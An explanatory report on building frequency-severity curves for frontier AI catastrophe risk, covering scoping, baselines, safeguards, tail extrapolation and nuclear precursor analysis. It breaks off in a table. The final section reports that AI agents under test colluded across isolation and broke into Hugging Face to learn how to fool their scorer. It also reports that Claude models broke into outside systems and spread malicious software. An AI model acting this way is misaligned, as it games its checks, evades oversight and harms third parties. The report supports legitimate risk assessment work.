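# Constructing frequency-severity curves for frontier AI catastrophe scenarios

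## What a frequency-severity curve shows and why it has been proposed for AI

A frequency-severity curve is a graph that shows how often harmful events of at least a given size are expected to occur. When size means the number of people killed, engineers usually call it an F-N curve, with F for frequency and N for the number of deaths. Safety regulators have long used such curves to assess the risks of chemical plants, dams and the transport of dangerous goods. Some researchers now want to apply similar reasoning to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their scenarios include an epidemic started with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids, and an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. The curve is hard to draw because few if any mass-casualty events of these kinds have happened.

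The severity of an event is the amount of harm it does, here counted in deaths. Its frequency is the expected number of such events per year, so a frequency of 0.01 means one event per hundred years on average. The curve plots the exceedance frequency, F(N), against N, where F(N) is the expected number of events per year that kill N or more people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the vertical axis as "the frequency at which such events might kill N or more people". An accident that kills 500 people counts towards F(10) and F(100) as well as F(500), so the curve can only stay level or fall as N grows.

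Some authors plot a probability instead of a frequency. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, plots the chance that a year's death toll exceeds a given number on the vertical axis. Probability and frequency are nearly equal for rare events but differ widely for frequent ones. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of 0.02 per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1.98%. At a rate of two per year, the chance is 86%.

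### A curve from four scenarios

In an example with invented numbers, engineers at a chemical depot beside a town have identified four ways the depot could kill people. They construct the curve by sorting these scenarios from most to least deadly and keeping a running total of their frequencies.

| Scenario | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | Running total, F(N) | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
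| Toxic cloud over the town | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| Tank explosion | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.00055 | 0.05 |
| Warehouse fire | 20 | 0.002 | 0.00255 | 0.04 |
| Loading accident | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02255 | 0.04 |

Only the toxic cloud kills 1,000 people, so F(1,000) is the cloud's frequency. Both the cloud and the explosion kill at least 100, so F(100) is the sum of their frequencies, about one event in 1,800 years. All four scenarios kill at least two people, and F(2) is about one event in 44 years. The graph is a series of steps. For example, F(500) equals F(1,000) because no scenario on the list has a death toll between those numbers. Real analyses have more steps but usually use the same method because, as TU Delft notes, analysts rarely know the true distribution of damage and have to approximate it with a finite set of scenarios.

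This graph shows a running total, unlike a risk matrix, the coloured grid on which many organisations place each hazard by likelihood and consequence. Suppose events killing 100 or more people must not happen more often than 0.0005 times a year. The cloud and the explosion each meet this limit, but their combined frequency exceeds it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* points out that a risk matrix generally leaves out this cumulative effect.

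Both axes are normally logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. This is because possible death tolls range from one person to about eight billion, almost ten factors of ten, and the frequencies can cover a similar span. On a linear axis ten centimetres long and ending at 1,000 deaths, the loading accident would sit a fifth of a millimetre from the corner. Logarithmic axes also turn a power law, in which F falls by a fixed factor every time N grows tenfold, into a straight line.

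The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths per year. An event that kills 20 people is counted in F(1), F(2), and so on up to F(20), so adding up F(N) over every whole number N counts its frequency twenty times, once for each death. For the depot, the area under the staircase is 2 × 0.02255 + 18 × 0.00255 + 80 × 0.00055 + 900 × 0.00005, or 0.18 deaths a year, which matches the total of the table's last column. In a smaller example from TU Delft, one accident kills 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100 per year and another kills 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which gives 0.2 deaths a year.

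This works only on ordinary axes. On a logarithmic plot, readers tend to dismiss the far right of the curve because the line is low there, which can be a serious mistake. The toxic cloud, for example, is 400 times rarer than the loading accident but contributes more expected deaths.

The graph adds information to the 0.18 because very different risks can have the same expected value. A machine with a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person and a dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100 people both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. The curve distinguishes these risks, and many people would want different rules for them.

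### Event rate times severity

When there are too many scenarios to list, or too few data to list them, analysts split the curve into two parts:

F(N) = event rate × probability that an event reaches N

The event rate is the expected number of events of the relevant kind per year, whatever their size. The other factor comes from the severity distribution, which gives the probabilities of different death tolls once an event has happened. The depot's event rate is 0.02255 per year and its F(100) is 0.00055 per year, so the chance that an accident there kills at least 100 people is 0.00055 divided by 0.02255, or about 2.4%. Expected annual deaths equal the event rate times the average death toll per event, which is about eight for the depot.

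Separating frequency from severity is useful because the two factors usually call for different evidence. How often people attempt something depends on their motives, access and opportunity, while how bad an attempt gets depends more on things like the infectiousness of a pathogen or the number of hospitals on one power grid. One factor can also change without the other. Doubling the event rate doubles F(N) at every N, which moves the whole curve up on logarithmic axes without changing its shape. A change that makes the worst outcomes more likely raises only the right-hand end. *Dark Speculation*, a paper on catastrophic risk from frontier AI discussed below, builds its model from the same two factors.

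### Criterion lines and the zone below them

A curve describes a risk but cannot settle whether the risk is acceptable. For that, regulators draw a criterion line on the same axes and treat a curve that crosses above it as intolerable. In general form the line is

F = C / N^a

where C is the frequency allowed for events that kill one person or more, and a sets how steeply the allowance falls as the death toll grows. On logarithmic axes the line is straight. Some lines also have a cut-off at a particular frequency or death toll.

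TU Delft calls a line with a = 1 risk-neutral: an event ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With a = 2 it must be a hundred times as rare, and the line is risk-averse. The usual reason for risk aversion is that the public reacts more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. The regulator's choice of a can determine whether the same depot passes. If C is 0.1, again an invented value, and a = 1, the limit at 1,000 deaths is 0.0001 events a year. The depot's figure is 0.00005, so it passes there, and it also passes at every other point. With a = 2 and the same C, the depot still just passes at two deaths, but at 1,000 its figure is 500 times the limit.

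Many regulators set two limits on risk. In HSE's framework, risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and the activity must stop or change whatever its benefits, except for exceptional reasons. Risks below the lower limit are broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually require further reductions. Between the limits, people tolerate a risk for the sake of the activity's benefits, on condition that the operator assesses it on the best available evidence, reviews it periodically, and keeps the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

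ALARP is a cost-benefit test deliberately weighted towards safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the typical reading, which is that an operator may stop once the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For example, a blast wall that removed the depot's explosion scenario would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, or 1.5 over thirty years. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million for each death prevented, with higher values for risks that people particularly dread, so the benefit is at least £1.5 million. The operator could hardly refuse to build the wall if it cost £2 million, but probably could if it cost £100 million. Between those figures the answer is a matter of judgement, which is why critics have called the principle vague.

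### Two kinds of uncertainty

A bus ride to work takes longer on some days than on others because of traffic and rain. This real difference between one event and the next is called variability. Someone who has just moved to town and taken the bus once also doesn't know how long the average trip takes, or how late the bus runs on a bad day. This is knowledge uncertainty, which technical authors often call epistemic uncertainty. A year of rides would remove most of the knowledge uncertainty but would not reduce the variability.

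A frequency-severity curve shows variability by spreading along the horizontal axis, because accidents differ in how many people they kill. Knowledge uncertainty is doubt about where the curve lies, and analysts show it as a band around the line. Suppose the toxic cloud at the depot could be ten times rarer or ten times more common than the engineers estimated. Almost all of the resulting uncertainty is at the high-severity end of the curve, which matters most for catastrophes. F(2) ranges only from 0.0225 to 0.023, while F(1,000) varies by a factor of 100 and expected annual deaths range from 0.135 to 0.63.

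For AI, the band is likely to be very wide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic and attributes it to the lack of historical data, gaps in risk analysis, outside researchers' limited access to the systems, and the way the systems are made. Developers produce an AI model by running an optimisation process over vast amounts of data, and they have no blueprint of its internal logic.

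### The appeal for AI, and the missing record

Most AI developers that have published safety rules limit what a model can do rather than how much harm it may cause. A typical rule is a capability threshold, under which the company must add safeguards once a model can, for example, give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with aviation and nuclear power, where limits refer to the likelihood and severity of harm. Capability is only a proxy for risk because it leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model and how well the rest of the world could defend itself. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model rather than its output. A frequency-severity curve gives that output in units that apply to every kind of threat. If a company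 knew F(10,000) for both biological misuse and cyberattack, it could see which deserved more of its safety budget. Capability thresholds in the two fields may correspond to quite different levels of danger without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues, who also print a generic F/N diagram, make this argument for stating limits as risk.

No developer or regulator appears to have published a full frequency-severity curve for AI catastrophe as of December 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk models. A few did specify a level of severity. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of people killed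 or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For certain kinds of attack, xAI's used more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures give a point on the curve's horizontal axis, severity, but not the frequency that goes with it. Companies have since revised their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's report card on AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, still found that quantitative thresholds were sometimes missing. It recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

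Expert surveys have the opposite gap, because they give probabilities for only one or two severities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The panel also considered a smaller AI harm event, but two points are too few to show most of the curve. Other surveys are even harder to place on the graph. In July 2026, Axios's *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported on a study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. At a constant rate, 10% over five years is about 0.021 events a year, which could be plotted on the vertical axis. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or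 cost more than $100 billion, among other criteria. A financial loss of that size need not kill anyone, so the estimate has no definite N.

The deeper reason the curve is missing is that there is no record to build it from. An engineer can calculate the frequency of the depot's toxic cloud from its parts. If maintenance logs show that a valve of this type sticks open once in ten years and the alarm fails one time in a hundred, and the wind blows towards the town one day in twenty, then the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or the 0.00005 per year in the table, provided the three are independent. Past accidents at similar depots give a rough check on this figure. Nuclear engineers do the same on a larger scale with fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, and event trees, which follow a failure forward to its possible outcomes.

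Analysts of AI catastrophe have no records from many similar systems and no list of past disasters to check their estimates against. They can still draw the tree, but they must rely on expert judgement for many of its branches. Ziosi and colleagues note that the proper use and limits of such judgement for frontier AI remain underexplored.

The tree may also omit some scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats this as the central limitation of current analysis, because many of the risks have been neither observed nor anticipated, so analysts cannot list all the events that need probabilities. The paper proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their probabilities and losses. According to the paper, this cannot eliminate the problem. In the depot example, adding a fifth scenario that nobody had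 thought of, which kills 10,000 people once in 100,000 years, would raise F(2) by less than 0.1% but would raise expected annual deaths from 0.18 to 0.28.

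## Deciding what the curve counts

Two teams can agree on every fact about a set of disasters and still draw different curves if they count events differently. One might count five linked attacks as five events and the other as one, or they might disagree about whether to include an attack in which a chatbot only translated a manual. The depot's engineers hardly faced this problem, since an explosion has an obvious time, place and cause. For AI, assessors have to settle such questions before they estimate anything. Ziosi and colleagues place this work in the first stage of risk management and write that the scope must include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

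All frequencies in the examples below are invented.

### One attack, a campaign or a cascade

Suppose a group releases a toxin in five cities over a month and kills 40 people in each, and that such campaigns happen once in a hundred years. A team that counts single attacks has five events with N = 40, so F(40) is 0.05 per year and F(200) is zero. A team that counts campaigns has one event with N = 200, so F(40) and F(200) are both 0.01 per year. The area under both curves is two expected deaths a year, but the campaign curve starts lower and extends further right. The two curves do equally well against a risk-neutral criterion line, because frequency times deaths peaks at 2 for both. Against a risk-averse line with a = 2, the campaign curve is five times worse.

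Single attacks are easier to match with historical records because each has a date and a place. But attacks by one group are not independent, which is a reason to count campaigns instead. If a group plans five attacks, an arrest after the first would probably prevent the other four. Suppose such a campaign has about a 1% chance of starting in a given year. A team that enters its attacks as independent events at 0.05 a year will calculate a 4.9% chance of at least one attack that year, instead of about 1%.

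The wording of California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety practices of frontier AI developers, is directly relevant to this choice. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft, which covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted version, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lowers the threshold to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but requires them to be victims of "a single incident", which the law does not define. The five-city campaign would easily have met the draft's threshold. It might not count under the enacted version if a court treated each city as a separate incident and few of the survivors had serious injuries.

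Deaths from slow cascades are harder to count. A cyberattack on a power grid might kill 30 people in the first week and 300 within a year, as hospitals postpone treatment and unrest spreads. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls such knock-on harms second-order effects and notes that the literature often neglects them. A time limit makes N definite, but a one-month limit would exclude most of an epidemic, and a ten-year limit would include deaths that nobody could confidently trace to the attack.

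Chin also distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. The gradual kind may have no definite start, which would make it impossible to count in events per year. Assessors could plot annual death tolls instead, but then the graph would not distinguish one large disaster from many small ones. It seems better to keep gradual harms off the curve and describe them separately.

### Deaths, dollars or both

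Deaths are the natural unit for comparison with industrial safety, and people rarely dispute what a death is. But a curve that counts only deaths leaves out purely financial disasters. For example, if an attack on payment systems that costs $20 billion and kills nobody has a frequency of 0.05 a year, and an epidemic that kills 2,000 people has a frequency of 0.001 a year, the curve will show only the epidemic.

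A curve in dollars includes both the epidemic and the cyberattack, but it needs a price for each death, usually the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per death, the epidemic's 2,000 deaths come to $20 billion, ignoring its other costs. This equals the loss from the cyberattack, and F($20 billion) is 0.051. At $5 million per death, the epidemic comes to $10 billion, and the cyberattack is the worst event on the graph. At $20 million, the epidemic comes to $40 billion and is worse than the cyberattack. Converting dollars into "equivalent deaths" is no better, because a reader who sees N = 2,000 can't tell whether anyone died.

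Legislators have mostly used a mixed scale, in which an event qualifies if it harms enough people or destroys enough property. This works for setting a floor but not for an axis, because an axis needs a single number for each event. SB 53 also adds deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 45 is above its floor even though N is only 10. The simplest remedy is to draw separate curves for deaths and dollars, without converting one into the other.

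### How much AI has to contribute

F(100), the yearly frequency of attacks that kill 100 or more people, depends on how much AI must contribute for an attack to count. For example, it might be 0.1 if the perpetrators need only have used an AI system at some stage, 0.03 if the system must have contributed materially by helping with a difficult step, and 0.005 if it must have been necessary, meaning the attack would have failed without it.

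The easiest test to apply is whether the attacker used AI at all, since investigators only have to find the chat logs. But nearly every attacker may soon have asked a chatbot something, and the curve would then approach the frequency of all attacks, even if AI made no difference to any of them.

Counting an attack only if AI was necessary for it is closer to what people usually mean by a cause, but nobody can observe how the attack would have gone without AI. This test also misses an attack that killed 1,000 people with a model's help but would have killed 10 anyway. And if either of two models would have given the attackers what they needed, neither model was necessary, though AI as a whole was.

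SB 53 uses a material contribution test, which avoids the worst of these problems. But the law doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as material, so two careful teams could still disagree. An assessment can set its own threshold, for example by requiring that AI at least doubled the chance of the event or its death toll. If AI help doubles an attempt's chance of success, about half of the successful attempts would have failed without it.

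An event also counts under SB 53 only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A curve based on this definition would leave out most cyberattacks in which human hackers direct the AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, also includes models that make large cyberattacks easier for people to carry out.

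### One model, one developer or all AI systems

A company about to release a model needs a curve for that model, because that is the risk it can change. A government needs a curve for all AI systems. For example, if ten developers each have an F(1,000) of 0.0001, each meets a limit of 0.0002, but their combined frequency is 0.001, five times the limit.

Even that sum is only approximate. It counts an attack twice if the perpetrators used two developers' models. If one developer withdraws its model, some attackers will switch to another, so the total falls by less than that developer's share. Some harms also belong on no single developer's curve. Chin describes risks that arise when several AI agents interact and no one can trace the damage to a single agent.

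The assessor must also decide how much of the system around a model to count, and which models to include. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompting, connected tools and surrounding software, so a curve for the bare model would probably understate the risk. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but California's legislators acknowledged in the same law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. There is no reason to exclude these models from a curve for society as a whole.

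### Total risk or the increase over a baseline

Hospitals preparing for an epidemic need to know the total risk, because patients need beds wherever the pathogen came from. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, it is more useful to know the uplift, the increase in risk over a baseline without the capability in question. The size of the uplift depends heavily on the baseline.

Suppose that in 2021 the frequency of deliberate epidemics killing 10,000 or more people was 0.001 a year. Cheaper DNA synthesis has since raised it to 0.002, and AI systems have added another 0.001, of which the newest model accounts for 0.0002. The total is now 0.003. The increase is 0.002 relative to 2021, but half of that comes from cheaper DNA synthesis. It is 0.001 relative to today's world without AI, and 0.0002 relative to today's world with every model except the newest.

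Developers would most like to report that last figure, but its baseline moves with each new model. If a rule lets each new model raise the frequency by at most 25% over what existing models already make possible, five models in a row could each raise it by 20% and pass, leaving the frequency about two and a half times as high as at the start. Against a fixed baseline, the second model would have failed, with a cumulative increase of 44%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Because the Forum is an industry body, its admission of the problem carries some weight.

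It also gives two arguments against fixed baselines: they could hold back a careful developer while its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and they don't account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. In June 2025, its members had not agreed on which baseline to use. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not produce. Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021.

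SB 53 makes an unusual compromise by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. The baseline therefore changes with what is available in libraries and on the ordinary internet, but a developer cannot exclude a risk because a rival's model provides the same information. This prevents most of the baseline creep, although text that a model wrote and someone later posted online might still count as publicly accessible.

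For a societal curve, the most informative baseline is today's world without AI, because it separates AI's effect from everything else that has changed. It is also the hardest to estimate, because that world can't be observed. Assessors should therefore publish the total as well as the uplift, so that readers can see if the total is rising, whichever baseline is used.

### Before or after safeguards

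Suppose attackers with unrestricted access to a model would cause 0.002 events a year that kill at least 1,000 people, and the developer's safeguards prevent 95% of them. The frequency after safeguards is then 0.0001 a year. The frequency before safeguards indicates how much depends on them and what might happen if the developer let anyone download the model. The frequency after safeguards is closer to the risk people face, as long as the safeguards work.

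Safeguards may not always work. If the frequency is 0.0001 with safeguards and 0.002 without them, a 1% chance that thieves have copied the model and stripped out its protections raises the frequency by about a fifth, to 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.002, or about 0.00012. An after-safeguards curve should include this kind of failure. OpenAI's governance framework uses residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, in deciding whether to deploy a model. It also treats the capabilities found in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

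Both versions of the curve are conditional. Each is valid only for the capabilities and safeguards it assumes, and should be labelled with them. Both versions should also include society's own defences, such as vaccines and backup generators.

### Severity floors in laws and company policies

A severity floor is the smallest harm that a rule or policy covers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same floor as SB 53. The amended text from the New York State Senate adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

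OpenAI has two floors. Its governance framework refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. That wording omits injuries, though the document says elsewhere that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. OpenAI's older, more general *Preparedness Framework* has the much higher "severe harm" floor described earlier. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising that policy, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying it to a new model on 1 September.

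The table places the floors on a logarithmic axis that starts at one death, with one centimetre for each factor of ten. The world's population is at 9.9 cm. The figures for the National Risk Register, the UK government's list of major emergencies, come from the Frontier Model Forum's summary. Where a floor includes injuries, the table counts every victim as a death.

| Rule or policy | People | Money | Position |
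|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1.7 cm |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | 1.7 cm |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | 3.0 cm |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | From about 3.3 cm |

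All of these floors are near the left of the axis. Chin's example of a catastrophe, several million deaths, is at about 6.5 cm. The gaps between the floors still matter, because if frequency falls tenfold whenever deaths rise tenfold, events that kill at least 50 people are 40 times as common as those that kill at least 2,000.

The monetary thresholds are high relative to the casualty thresholds. The state laws' thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people work out to $20 million per victim, and the Preparedness Framework's $200 billion and 2,000 people work out to $100 million. The drafters probably did not mean to put a price on each victim, but both figures are far above HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million per death, so a purely financial disaster has to be very large to qualify.

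A low floor is the better choice for a new assessment. It leaves the rest of the curve unchanged and includes smaller events, which are more frequent and so give assessors more chances to check their estimates.

### A sample scope statement

An imaginary assessment for 2027 could define its scope as follows. The curve shows the expected number of events beginning in 2027, anywhere in the world, in which more than 50 people die through biological misuse, cyber misuse or loss of control. Harmful acts by the same group or AI system under the same plan count as one event if no more than 90 days separate each act from the next. The death toll, N, is the number of people who die within three years of the first harmful act and would otherwise have survived that period, including patients whom a disabled hospital could not treat. The assessment lists injuries and financial losses in separate tables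 and does not convert them into deaths. An event counts, with its whole death toll, if general-purpose AI systems together at least doubled its probability or its death toll compared with the world of 2027 without such systems. This includes systems of any size, from any developer, released or not, with whatever tools people have connected to them. The assessors assume the safeguards in operation on 1 January 2027 and include the chance that these fail, that attackers bypass them or that someone steals a model. A second graph shows all events of the same kinds, with and without AI, so that readers can see both the total risk and the uplift. The curve excludes acts of war by states and gradual harms with no identifiable first act, which the assessment describes in words.

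## Using past incidents and near misses to estimate events that have not happened

The imaginary assessment for 2027 counts events that kill more than 50 people and that AI made at least twice as likely or twice as deadly. No clear case is on record. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that analysts have little data on harm of any size that they can link directly to AI, which makes risk models hard to check. Assessors therefore have to start from a run of years without a qualifying event, attacks that killed dozens, near misses, or lists of minor incidents.

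### Quiet years

If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This chance falls as λ rises, so assessors can rule out any rate that would make it less than 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T per year.

Fifty years without an event give an upper bound of 0.06 events a year, or one in 17 years. That is 1,200 times the frequency of the depot's toxic cloud, and lowering the bound to that frequency would take 60,000 years without an event. The bound is not a best guess, because lower rates fit the record better. A true rate of zero fits it perfectly, and a rate of 0.014 a year would have given an even chance of fifty years without an event.

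For AI, T is much less than fifty years. ChatGPT was released only four years ago, at the end of 2022, which gives a bound of 0.75 mass-casualty events a year. Even four years is too long a period to use, because the rate has hardly been steady, since the systems of 2022 could do far less than today's. If assessors count only the roughly three months in which systems like the current ones have existed, the bound is 12 events a year, which is too high to rule out any rate that anyone believes.

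The bound is also a horizontal line on the graph. If no event has killed 100 people, then none has killed a million either, so F(100) and F(1,000,000) get the same limit.

Industries with many similar sites can get a tighter upper bound for each site by pooling their records. A thousand depots with no disaster in fifty years give 50,000 depot-years, so the bound for one depot is 0.00006 a year. But the bound for all thousand together is still 0.06 a year, and a societal curve for AI covers all systems together, so pooling does not tighten it. Murray and colleagues mention that for biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can have been. That limit applies only to past risk, with the AI systems of those years.

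### Extending the line from smaller attacks

Small disasters are more common than large ones, and in many fields their frequencies fall along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. An assessor can measure the line where there are data and extend it to the right. If M is a death toll with a known exceedance frequency, then

F(N) = F(M) × (M / N)^b

where b is the tail exponent. Suppose events that kill 10 or more people happen twice a year. A million is 100,000 times 10, so with b = 1 the frequency at a million is 2 divided by 100,000, or 0.00002 a year. With b = 1.5 it is about 300 times lower. The table gives the results for three exponents, on the assumption that no event can kill more than eight billion people.

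| Tail exponent | F(1,000,000) per year | One event in | Expected deaths per year, all events | Expected deaths per year, events killing a million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00002 | 50,000 years | 430 | 200 |
| 1.4 | 0.0000002 | 5 million years | 70 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.00000006 | 16 million years | 60 | 0.2 |

With an exponent of 1, nearly half of all expected deaths come from events that are unlikely to happen even once in 50,000 years, but with an exponent of 1.5, such events add very little. At exponents of 1 and below, the average death toll would be infinite without a cap, so the total depends on where the assessor sets the cap.

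The best-known attempt to measure the exponent for deliberate attacks is *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012). Clauset and Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 and asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people in their data, and fitted a power law to the remaining attacks that killed at least 10. The largest of these killed about 500. They then drew 10,000 random resamples of the data, refitted the power law to each, and estimated a chance of about 30% (90% interval 20% to 41%) of at least one attack as deadly as New York's in the forty years.

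The paper reports an exponent of 2.4 for the probability of each exact death toll. The exponent for the probability of a given toll or more is one lower, about 1.4. The margin of error is 0.1 either way, which changes the estimated probability by a factor of about three in each direction when extrapolating from 10 deaths to a million.

The choice of curve is a bigger problem. On logarithmic axes the power law is a straight line, while two alternatives, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, bend downwards. Statistical tests could not distinguish these alternatives from the power law, and they gave chances of 11% and 19%. When Clauset and Woodard used an algorithm to choose where the straight part of the line begins, the power law gave 35%. The range of 11–35% corresponds to a frequency between 0.003 and 0.011 a year, which is good agreement by the standards of catastrophe modelling.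 But that agreement is at 2,749 deaths, and at higher death tolls the two bending curves fall further and further below the power law, without limit.

Grouping the attacks differently also changed the estimate. International attacks alone, which made up 12% of the database, gave a tail exponent of only about 0.93 and a 48% chance of an attack on the scale of New York's. The true chance for this subset cannot be higher than for the full database, which includes every international attack. Modelling each type of weapon separately gave 56%. The headline range therefore understates how much the estimate depends on the modeller's choices.

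For 2012–2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of another such attack if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year. At 400 a year the chance was 4–12%, and at 10,000 it was 64–94%. One decade could hardly prove the middle forecast wrong, since neither an attack nor the absence of one would have been surprising.

A published comment, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) answered that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a surprisingly smooth pattern, given how much chance affects each one, so the frequency of small attacks may be a sound guide to the frequency of large ones. The data give this some support. The number of deadly attacks rose about twentyfold, from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, yet the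 share that killed 10 or more stayed near 8%.

If AI only leads more people to attempt the kinds of attack that already happen, the whole curve shifts up and the old exponent remains usable. If AI gives attackers a new kind of weapon, the old exponent does not apply, because it describes attacks with different weapons. Explosives contributed most to Clauset and Woodard's estimate, and a bomb can kill only the people near it, whereas an infection spreads. Extending a curve fitted to bombings out to a million deaths therefore provides no evidence about epidemics. Epidemics and cyberattacks each have their own severity data.

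### Near misses at nuclear plants

At the depot, a toxic cloud reaches the town only if a valve sticks, the alarm fails and the wind blows toward the town. Suppose the valve has stuck twice in twenty years and the alarm worked both times. The engineers use the alarm's usual failure rate of 1 in 100, rather than its perfect record in those two incidents, and the 1 in 20 chance that the wind blows toward the town. Each stuck valve therefore had a 0.0005 chance of becoming a disaster. Two stuck valves in twenty years give an estimate of 0.00005 disasters a year, the same as the figure in the depot's table. For the same twenty years, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 a year.

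America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked this way since 1979. In 1978 a review group recommended analysing precursor events, and the Three Mile Island accident the next year added to the pressure to do so, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main purpose was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants. That makes the programme a fair model for a societal curve.

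For each event that tripped a reactor, NRC staff calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. They do this by mapping the observed failures onto the accident sequences in a risk model, as a 1999 NRC paper describes. If equipment was out of order but the reactor kept running, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

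The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows how many event reports must be screened to find a few precursors. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141. Nine of the rest were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth precursor that had no report. Over ten years there were 74 precursors. Two of them, in both of which a plant lost outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Omitting those two would leave out under 3% of the precursors but cut the risk estimate to about a third of its proper value.

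The method estimates the frequency of a single outcome, core damage. It does not estimate the resulting deaths, so the severity distribution has to come from other models.

### The 2026 break-ins as precursors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

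Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, a model published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

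Nobody died in these events, and none of them belongs on the curve. They can still count as precursors to loss of control if they share some of its causal steps.

| Causal step | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into outside systems without permission | Yes | Yes |
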